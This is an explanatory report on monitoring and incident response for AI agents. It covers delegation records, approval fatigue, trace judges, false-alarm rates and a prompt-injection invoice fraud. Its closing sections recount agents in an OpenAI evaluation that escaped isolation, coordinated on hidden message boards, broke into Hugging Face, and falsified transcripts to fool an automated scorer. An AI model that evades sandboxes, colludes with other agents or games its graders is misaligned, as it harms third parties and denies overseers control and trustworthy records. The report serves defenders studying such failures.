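The identity in a policy record often involves more than one name. The accounts clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier, and the agent asks a sub-agent to check the bank account. Each request passes on authority, ideally less than the requester has. The clerk can edit suppliers' records, the agent can only read them and send payments, and the sub-agent can only read them.

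Sharing the clerk's credentials with an agent hides this chain, because every log entry shows only the clerk's name. Giving the agent its own account solves that problem, but the agent may still be working for several people at once.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs aren't enough to determine which delegation an action belonged to. If a log has at least two events and doesn't record delegations, its events could be divided between two delegations in more than one way. The log would be the same in each case, so no analysis of it can show which division is right.

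In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a message there and writes a report, and each step has its own trace. An investigator who groups the events by time finds one job. Grouping by tool gives two jobs, and grouping by trace gives five. (Another example in the paper doesn't work, because both of its groupings come out the same, but the general proof doesn't depend on it.)

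The remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to the logged-in user and attaches it to every tool call. A sub-agent's delegation also records its parent. An investigator can then use a single filter to find everything done under the clerk's instruction, including the sub-agent's work. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unknown, so that nobody mistakes missing data for an action without a delegation.

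The tests mostly used simulated activity. In two of three workflows, grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% and 4% of a delegation's events, because parallel steps and retries had scattered them across many traces. In the third, it recovered all of them because each delegation happened to produce a single trace. The proposed records recover every event that passes through the gateway, but only because the gateway writes into each record which delegation the event belongs to.

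The overhead measurements are more informative. In a small deployment with real tool calls, records grew from 341 to 588 bytes per event, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad also found that typical investigative queries took 1–3 steps to write, down from 6–14, but they didn't measure how long analysts took.

Delegation records show under whose authority an agent acted, but not whether that person wanted the result. The fraudulent payment would appear under the clerk's delegation, just as an honest one would. Mishra and Sharad suggest watching for agents that start to use new kinds of data or take new kinds of action under an existing delegation without new approval, such as reading staff salaries while preparing a sales summary. That could help in other cases, but not with the invoice fraud, because that run looked like any other.

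### How carefully people approve requests

When a rule is set to "ask", the payment's safety depends on how carefully the clerk checks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless.

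Anthropic tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that repeated prompts wear people down, a problem known as approval fatigue. The exact numbers are less certain because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product.

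Some developers admit they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

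*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically because users had turned prompts off, and 31 (with some overlap) involved prompts that gave users little to check. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

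### Ways to ask less often

An operator can reduce prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox must be set up correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox would do little for the invoice agent, whose job is to send money out of the company.

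Some products ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully or disagree with more of them. But a plan to read an email, look up the supplier and pay the invoice would look fine to a clerk, who would approve it before the agent had read any instructions hidden in the email.

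Yan's study casts doubt on standing rules as a way to save people from repeated decisions. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another group saw only the actions that a model had passed on to them. The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

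The group with standing rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided every action and 53.9% for the group that had the model's help. After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than the group that decided every action. Its difference from the model-assisted group wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

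Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Part of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the actions they would probably have refused. That can't explain the lower overall blocking rate in the group with standing rules, because the rate counts those automatic refusals. The study doesn't establish why people who wrote rules were more lenient, and they may treat their own accounts differently than they did in a simulated day with no real money at stake. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, which weakens the comparison.

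Another approach is to have software screen each call and involve a person only when the risk is high. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, from May 2026, found no production system that did this. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, which became the default for many users in August, comes close to this approach. A classifier reviews each call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

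In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. That figure covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which no attack succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks off, so the classifier had few successful attacks to prevent. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks built to defeat it. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and companies should do the same for large payments.

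### What to show the person who decides

Hossain and colleagues kept the number of prompts fixed and varied what the screen showed. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent reconciles invoices and is allowed to send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and then it asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless on its own.

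| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary seems to help further, with an adjusted result 7.9 points better than the full log's, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It didn't help when the violation depended on several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the summary or the full log.

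More information also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, thirty invoices a day would take the clerk about 17 minutes, and by the end of the month the clerk might no longer be reading the prompts. The company's new rule avoids most of this reading because the clerk sees a prompt only when the account number differs from the one on file. For the fraudulent invoice, the prompt should show that the agent wants to pay 9035, that this number came from the email, and that the company has always paid 4471. The clerk can then call the supplier on the phone number in the company's records, not the one in the email.

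## How are risk events detected and ranked, and how often are the alerts right?

A dashboard can flag a suspicious payment if the company has written a rule about account numbers. Agents can also do harm in ways that nobody has written a rule for, so dashboards use several kinds of detector to flag risk events. All of these detectors miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. Because harmful actions are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

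### Four ways to mark an event

A fixed rule, like the company's, is fast, takes little computation and gives the analyst a clear reason for each alert. But it catches only what its author anticipated. A limit of €10,000 per payment would have missed the fraud, because the invoice was for only €8,400. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds that rules are poor at detecting new risks and implied harm.

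Baseline detectors flag departures from an agent's past behaviour, much as they do for staff accounts. Chelmo (2026), in *OWASP Defines AI Agent Risk. Behavioral Analytics Detects It*, lists signals such as unusual token use, an action the agent has never taken, and an abnormal sequence of steps. Chelmo works for Exabeam, which sells this kind of software, and gives no measurements. The fraudulent run had the usual three tool calls in the usual order, so a baseline of tool calls would miss it. A baseline of receiving accounts would flag 9035 as new, but it would also flag the first payment to every new supplier.

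A classifier trained on harmless and harmful runs can score new ones. One that uses only the sequence of calls has the same problem as the baseline, but one that uses the behaviour graph can detect that the account number came from an email and not from the supplier's record. Like the payee rule, it would still miss a fraud in which the attacker had already changed that record.

The last method, which AgentSight also uses, is to have a language model read the trace and judge whether the agent's actions fit its task. If the trace includes the email, the model can detect that the hidden lines contain instructions for whoever processes the invoice, though those lines might mislead the model as well as the agent.

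Small "guard models", which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe, are a poor substitute for this judge. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to reconcile an invoice but pays it instead. The supplier and the amount are correct, but the user authorised only a review. Nothing in the text reads as harmful, so a guard built for moderating chat has little evidence of a problem. Jiao and Anderson tested three guards on pairs of runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guards' scores identified the unsafe run no better than chance, although they did much better on openly harmful content.

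### How Agent-Sentry combines the methods

*Agent-Sentry* checks each call that has an outside effect, such as sending money or email, before the call runs. It uses a classifier for most calls, then a list of known values, and finally a language model for the few calls that remain unclear.

The software has the agent report where each argument of a tool call came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. It also separates tools that return trusted data, such as the company's own records, from tools that return text outsiders can write, such as email.

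The classifier turns each call into 17 numbers. Some describe its place in the run, such as how many retrievals came before it. Others describe the arguments, such as the share that came from untrusted sources, or the longest chain of untrusted sources that a value passed through. Several cover only sensitive arguments, including account numbers, recipients and passwords. The last number counts the values that appear word for word in untrusted text, whatever source the agent reported. From these, the classifier estimates the probability p that the call is malicious:

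- p below 0.33: allow the call
- p of 0.66 or more: block the call
- anything between: treat the call as ambiguous

An ambiguous call goes ahead if its sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model compares the call with the user's request and a short excerpt of the untrusted text. It should allow a value that comes from ordinary content, such as the body of a bill, and block one that comes from a passage that contains instructions.

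This would probably stop the invoice fraud, because the account number came from an email, 9035 isn't a known value, and the hidden lines are clearly an instruction. But if the attacker had forged a whole invoice and printed 9035 where the bank details normally go, the model might well allow the payment. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

The system was tested on recorded runs of seven agents, in areas such as banking, travel, shopping and code. The larger collection, created for the study from 757 generated tasks and many rewordings, had 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. A smaller collection, from the public test sets AgentDojo and AgentDyn, had 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks. Another version of the system replaces the learned classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written checks.

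| Version | Where it learned | Where the researchers tested it | Attacks stopped | Legitimate runs preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Own collection | Held-out part of the same collection | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Hand-written checks | Own collection | Held-out part of the same collection | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Learned | Own collection | Public tasks | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Hand-written checks | Own collection | Public tasks | 95.0% | 79.1% |
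| Hand-written checks | Public tasks | The same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The abstract gives the figures in the bottom row, which are the least informative because the researchers tested the rules on the same runs they had used to fit them. The tests on unfamiliar tasks, where the learned version blocked more than a third of legitimate runs, are a better guide to a new deployment.

The researchers attribute this partly to how the public tasks are written. A typical task tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so every detail of a legitimate payment comes from untrusted text. The invoice agent's job is similar, since the amount always comes from an email. The company should therefore train the classifier on its own agent's runs before letting it block anything.

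The layers save time more than they improve accuracy. On the researchers' own collection, the language model alone stopped 95.4% of attacks and preserved 98.0% of legitimate runs, about as good as the full system. But it took 1.2 seconds per call and did much worse with an untuned prompt. The full system with the learned classifier sent only 3.1% of calls to the language model.

### Can a baseline fit an agent that varies?

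The drop on unfamiliar tasks shows the main problem with baselines, which is that new behaviour may be harmful or harmless. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether baselines that learn only from successful runs can detect silent failures, in which an agent stops before the job is done and reports no error. These failures aren't attacks, but the method for detecting them is the same.

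Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Transcript length was useful for airline tasks, where it scored 0.740, but not for retail tasks, where it scored 0.456. A baseline built on the text of the run scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but only 0.547 when a different model did, although the agent hadn't changed.

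A baseline that used the agent model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) was steadier, scoring 0.781 and 0.810 under the same two conditions. However, most operators who rent a model from a provider can't read its activations.

The more practical approach is to base the comparison on features that stay constant each time the agent does the job. One of *Agent-Sentry*'s hand-written checks allows retrievals in a different order, while another warns when an argument comes from a kind of source that never supplied it before. The invoice agent may look up a supplier once or three times, but the account number should always come from the supplier's record. A baseline of argument sources can capture that pattern even if the agent's steps vary a lot.

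Once staff notice such a pattern, they can turn it into a fixed rule, so the baseline is most useful for patterns they haven't noticed. The company also has to relearn the baseline when it changes the agent's model or tools. If the fraud had already happened during the learning period, the baseline would include email as a normal source of account numbers.

Baselines can work for an agent with a narrow job, but they are much less promising for a general assistant that both books travel and edits code, because little of its behaviour stays constant.

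### How well do models judge traces?

Researchers test judges on recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Precision is the share of a judge's alerts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe runs it catches. The F1 score combines the two.

R-Judge is an early collection of 564 short records, published in 2024. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from the same year, scored an F1 of 74.6% on it. Their AgentAuditor stores labelled runs with an explanation of each label, finds the three most similar to a new run, and adds them as worked examples to the prompt of the model judging the new run. This raised the F1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 82.3% to 96.3%. The model's accuracy with AgentAuditor was 96.1%, slightly above the 95.7% average for a single human annotator. Luo and colleagues found that the gain shrinks when labels are wrong, so an operator who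 wants the same benefit needs correctly labelled examples.

Newer models do well on R-Judge without such help, but they score lower on other collections. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges in September. The table covers the two with the best average F1: GLM-5.2, a general language model that explains its verdicts, and JEV, which gives fixed-choice answers without explanations.

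| Collection | Median steps per run | JEV precision | JEV recall | GLM-5.2 precision | GLM-5.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 3 | 92.6% | 84.7% | 99.2% | 88.2% |
| ATBench, early release | 5 | 88.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 77.3% |
| TraceSafe | 8 | 72.2% | 63.8% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| MCPHunt | 12 | 54.7% | 69.1% | 79.8% | 31.2% |

Longer runs may partly explain the decline, but the collections also differ in other ways. MCPHunt covers data leaks between MCP servers, and only 22% of its runs are unsafe, compared with about half in the others. This lower share alone reduces precision, because there are more harmless runs to flag by mistake. Wang and Gao also revised the labels of TraceSafe and MCPHunt.

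One proposal is to screen every trace with JEV and send suspicious ones to a second judge that gives reasons for its verdicts. The saving would be large, since a million traces would cost about $195 with JEV and $14,900 with GLM-5.2. But any unsafe run that JEV misses would never reach the second judge, and JEV missed 31% of the unsafe runs on MCPHunt.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect unsafe agent runs. Its full version contains 1,000 runs, including some in which a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score of the models tested, at 76.7%. It flagged 87.1% of unsafe runs, but nearly a third of its alerts were false. The guard model LlamaGuard3-8B flagged only 3.8% of unsafe runs.

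A judge can have a high catch rate because it flags almost everything. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether newer models could tell which long runs contained a decision that the user should hear about. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 64%, 84% and 90% of the runs that warranted disclosure, but it also flagged 28%, 52% and 88% of those that didn't. On the third benchmark, where it caught the most, it could barely tell the two groups apart. Naagarajan and Streif similarly found that a smaller model called 99% of runs failures.

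Training a detector for the task can greatly reduce false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), which covers early signs of failure in teams of agents, a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 85.8% for the older GPT-4.1.

Much of a trained detector's advantage can disappear on unfamiliar data. Jiao and Anderson built a detector that passes the trace through an open model and uses the model's internal states instead of prompting the model for a verdict. Its F1 score, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, had a mean of 86.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for the best guard model. When they left each benchmark out of training and then tested on it, the detector averaged 65.7% and the guard model 61.1%. An operator should expect results closer to these held-out scores, at least until it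 has labelled runs of its own.

### A thousand false alerts for ten true ones

Benchmark precision is a poor guide to the alerts a company will see, because harmful actions are much rarer in real work. Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

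false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision = 10 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 alerts are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless calls. Reviewing every alert at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless calls.

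The judges above are far from that level. JEV's scores on MCPHunt imply that it flagged about 17% of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand were harmful and JEV's error rates stayed the same, about one in 240 of its alerts would be correct. For GLM-5.2, roughly one in 70 would be correct, but it would miss more than two-thirds of the harmful runs.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms in four benchmark tests of safety monitors came from safe runs. The share of false alarms would be higher in a company where harm is rarer than in these benchmarks.

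A company can limit the workload by deciding first how many false alarms it can afford. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) expresses this as choosing the alarm threshold t that solves:

maximise R₁(t), subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

Here R₁ is the share of harmful cases the detector catches, R₀ is the share of harmless cases it flags, and α is the false-alarm budget. If the company has time to review 50 false alerts among a million calls, α is 0.005%. It should compare detectors by the share of harmful cases each catches within that budget. A score that averages over all thresholds, as Naagarajan and Streif's does, includes many thresholds the company would never use.

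Naagarajan and Streif's alarm setting allows the monitor to flag 10% of good runs. If 1% of runs failed and the monitor caught every one, only about one alert in eleven would point to a real failure. They sensibly recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

### Labels and severity levels

Many security tools label an event with a category from a public list, which helps staff count similar events and find advice. Agent-BOM's audit rules follow one such list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which includes tool misuse, excessive privileges and rogue agents. The invoice fraud would count as tool misuse, and also as goal hijacking because the attacker's text changed what the agent was trying to do.

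MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, published by the US research organisation MITRE. It groups techniques, such as prompt injection, by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. An ATLAS label helps an investigator work out how far an attack has got, and an OWASP label helps in deciding what to fix, but neither measures how likely an alert is to be true.

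Automatic labels are also much less reliable than the alerts. ATBench uses its own categories: 8 sources of risk, 14 ways an agent can fail and 10 kinds of harm. On unsafe runs, GPT-5.4 named the right source 33.6% of the time, the right failure 13.5% and the right harm 30.2%. OWASP's categories might be easier or harder to apply, but a dashboard chart of "events by type" is somewhat suspect if a model assigned the types.

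Severity levels are meant to show what to deal with first. Palo Alto Networks defines four for its agent security product:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could lead to a catastrophe, such as a large-scale data breach | An agent with no authentication |
| High | Could lead to a significant breach, or leaves a serious gap in monitoring | A user's attempt to inject a malicious prompt |
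| Medium | Weakens an agent's security but isn't an emergency | An agent unused for over 30 days |
| Low | An operational problem that poses no security threat | Errors that interrupt a scan |

The product gives each type of risk a fixed level. Two unused agents are both rated Medium, even if one can send payments and the other can only read the canteen menu. An attempted prompt injection is rated High whether or not it worked, so staff have to read the conversation to find out. These levels are a reasonable starting point, but the company using the product has to combine them with what it knows about each agent.

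### Grouping and ranking the alerts

Showing all the alerts from one session as a single case can reduce the workload. Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 sessions of 20 calls each. If the 1,000 false alerts occur in clusters of five per session, analysts have 200 harmless sessions to review instead of 1,000 separate alerts. If the false alerts are scattered at random, analysts still have about 990 sessions to review.

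Alerts seem to cluster somewhat within sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls that leak data, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary calls. If each call had the same independent chance of a flag, about 69% of sessions would have contained at least one flag, but 59% did. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, so a company that halted every flagged session would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

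Analysts can also start with the alerts that could do the most damage. A simple way to rank them is by expected loss:

expected loss = probability that the alert is true × loss if it is

Analysts can rank alerts by expected loss, which is the chance that an alert is true multiplied by the amount at stake. An alert on an €8,400 payment with a 1% chance of being true has an expected loss of €84, while one on a €50 refund with a 20% chance has an expected loss of €10. The payment therefore comes first, even though its alert is probably false. If only 20 of the 200 sessions include a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, analysts can review those in the morning and leave the rest for later. However, an attacker who steals small amounts, or who is still only reading files, may stay near the bottom of the list.

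The loss from a risk event is often easier to estimate than its probability. Yan and colleagues ranked 510 alarms by the monitors' own risk scores and found true and false alarms mixed throughout, and no cut-off separated them. A score of 0.9 on a dashboard therefore shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of harm unless someone has checked such scores against past alerts.

One method trains a separate model to find false alarms. The model learns from runs that the monitor passed and a person confirmed as safe, then looks for flagged runs that resemble them, adjusting for differences between flagged and unflagged runs. Reviewers see the most likely false alarms first so they can clear them quickly. When reviewers had time to check only 5% of the alarms, this method found a third more false alarms than the best earlier one. It leaves the original alerts in place, which is wise because an attack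 that resembles legitimate work could also be ranked as a likely false alarm.

Too many false alerts also change how people respond to true ones. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated false warnings made people trust a system less and respond less readily. Anthropic's test of approval fatigue suggests a similar effect. Neither result comes from security teams watching agents, but those teams also have limited time and attention. If a team can properly review only a random fifth of its 1,010 alerts, it will find about two of the ten harmful calls, even though the detector flagged nearly all of them.

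## What have real incidents shown about monitoring and response?

When an alert looks real, someone has to decide what to stop, often before anyone knows what happened. Several incidents from the summer of 2026 show how such decisions went. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

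### The steps of a response

The response to an agent incident has five steps: confirm it, contain it, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened, and notify the people affected.

To confirm an incident, staff check that the suspicious action took place and that nobody authorised it. For the invoice agent, an analyst would check that the payment to 9035 went out and ask the head of accounts whether anyone had approved that account. The dashboard must supply the trace, the owner's name and a description of what the agent is supposed to do.

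To contain the incident, staff stop the agent's runs, suspend its identity so it can't start new ones, and revoke its credentials. They need a list of active runs, of every credential the agent held or read, and of any accounts it created. If a mistaken stop would do little harm, they shouldn't wait for full confirmation. Suspending the invoice agent for an hour delays about four payments, while leaving it running could lose another €8,400.

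Containment can destroy evidence, because rebuilding a machine erases its files. Unless the harm is still spreading, staff should first copy the traces, emails, agent's memory and disk. The dashboard should let them suspend automatic deletion with one control and export the records in their original form.

Investigators need records with shared identifiers and reliable times to reconstruct events, and a search that covers many runs at once. They also need a list of the outside systems the agent touched, with the data and credentials involved, so they can notify the people affected. In the invoice case, they would need to notify the bank and the supplier, whose mailbox a thief still controls. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting.

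The steps overlap in practice. Reconstructing events often reveals another account to suspend, and a phone call to a victim may confirm the incident.

### OpenAI's warnings in May and June

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. The agents ran in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

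Agents in training runs had already begun using this store to leave notes for one another. On May 12, one asked for a file that it needed for its task but couldn't reach. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report describes no action in response.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were also using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

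Their decision is easier to understand because a scan looks like ordinary work in a hacking exercise, where agents are supposed to probe computers. But the exercise gave each agent its own target, and the company's network wasn't one of them. An alert that showed the permitted targets beside the scanned addresses would have made the mismatch harder to miss.

The run continued for another week, until heavy use by agents crashed the store late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that gave the agents lasting control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weak points it had found and reported the flaw to the store's developer, JFrog.

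The technical clean-up was quick and mostly sound, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI treated the event as a compromised server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again by a different route. That afternoon they set up a new message board. Closing the old route had not removed the research model's tendency to look for others, and OpenAI notes that the model had trained while the old message board and internet route were available.

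### From the attack to the July 19 alert

Between July 10 and July 13, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems using flaws in its software and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, collected more credentials, and copied private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert at OpenAI during those days.

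Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts attached to the package store. The alert concerned a new break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37.

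In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of one of the underlying machines. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. They removed 22 such accounts in all. Because agents can create accounts like these, a list of an agent's official identities isn't enough to contain it.

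Preserved evidence then connected the two incidents. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on July 20 they contacted the company to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

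Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by July 23. On July 29 it found and stopped one more little-used version, the kind a kill switch will miss if nobody has listed it.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected an intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security records. The software flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, as no single record revealed it. Staff then closed the flaws, removed the intruders' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

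The security team cut off access on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that day. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the duration. The recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them. The difference matters because investigators have to decide which days of logs to search and determine which safeguards were active at the time.

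Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend slowed the company's response, though the company doesn't say so.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox, which the agents had used as a base, and matched them with records from its own servers, according to a company passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's logs alone would have given a much less detailed account.

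Grouping the actions produced about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each. At one minute per item, a person would need 293 hours to read every action, or 105 hours to read every cluster. Hugging Face had language-model agents do the reading, and says they finished in hours what would usually take days.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total number of actions is a better measure of the investigators' workload than of the damage. A dashboard for reconstructing incidents should let investigators separate attempts from actions that changed something. It should also keep the failed attempts, because they can reveal what an intruder was looking for.

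Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the records because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. An operator can test this in an afternoon with records from an old incident.

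The two companies' timelines don't fully agree. Dubach, following Hugging Face, puts the agents' first command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's first confirmed case is from 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The companies may mean different machines, or one may have a record that the other lacks. The gap makes it harder to work out which credential the agents used first.

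### What independent investigators found in the logs

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs and a copy of the main message board.

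The board showed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They shared stolen credentials, assigned tasks and warned one another to avoid shared equipment. A dashboard that displays one trace at a time would have shown hundreds of agents misusing a package store, but not that they were working together.

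Even a rule that only counted new entries in the store per hour might have raised the alarm. By July 20, the part that the agents used as a message board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were pieces of messages or shared files. After an initial inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use.

The transcripts also included the models' reasoning, which gave evidence of their motives. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Hiding the answers better would help against agents looking for solutions, but not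 much against agents trying to fool the scorer.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. They falsified at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, this way. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

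OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means different runs or a different copy of the logs. Its statement appears in a discussion of training, while the independent investigation covered the evaluation runs in July. Until OpenAI explains the discrepancy, checking an agent's transcript against machine and network records is safer.

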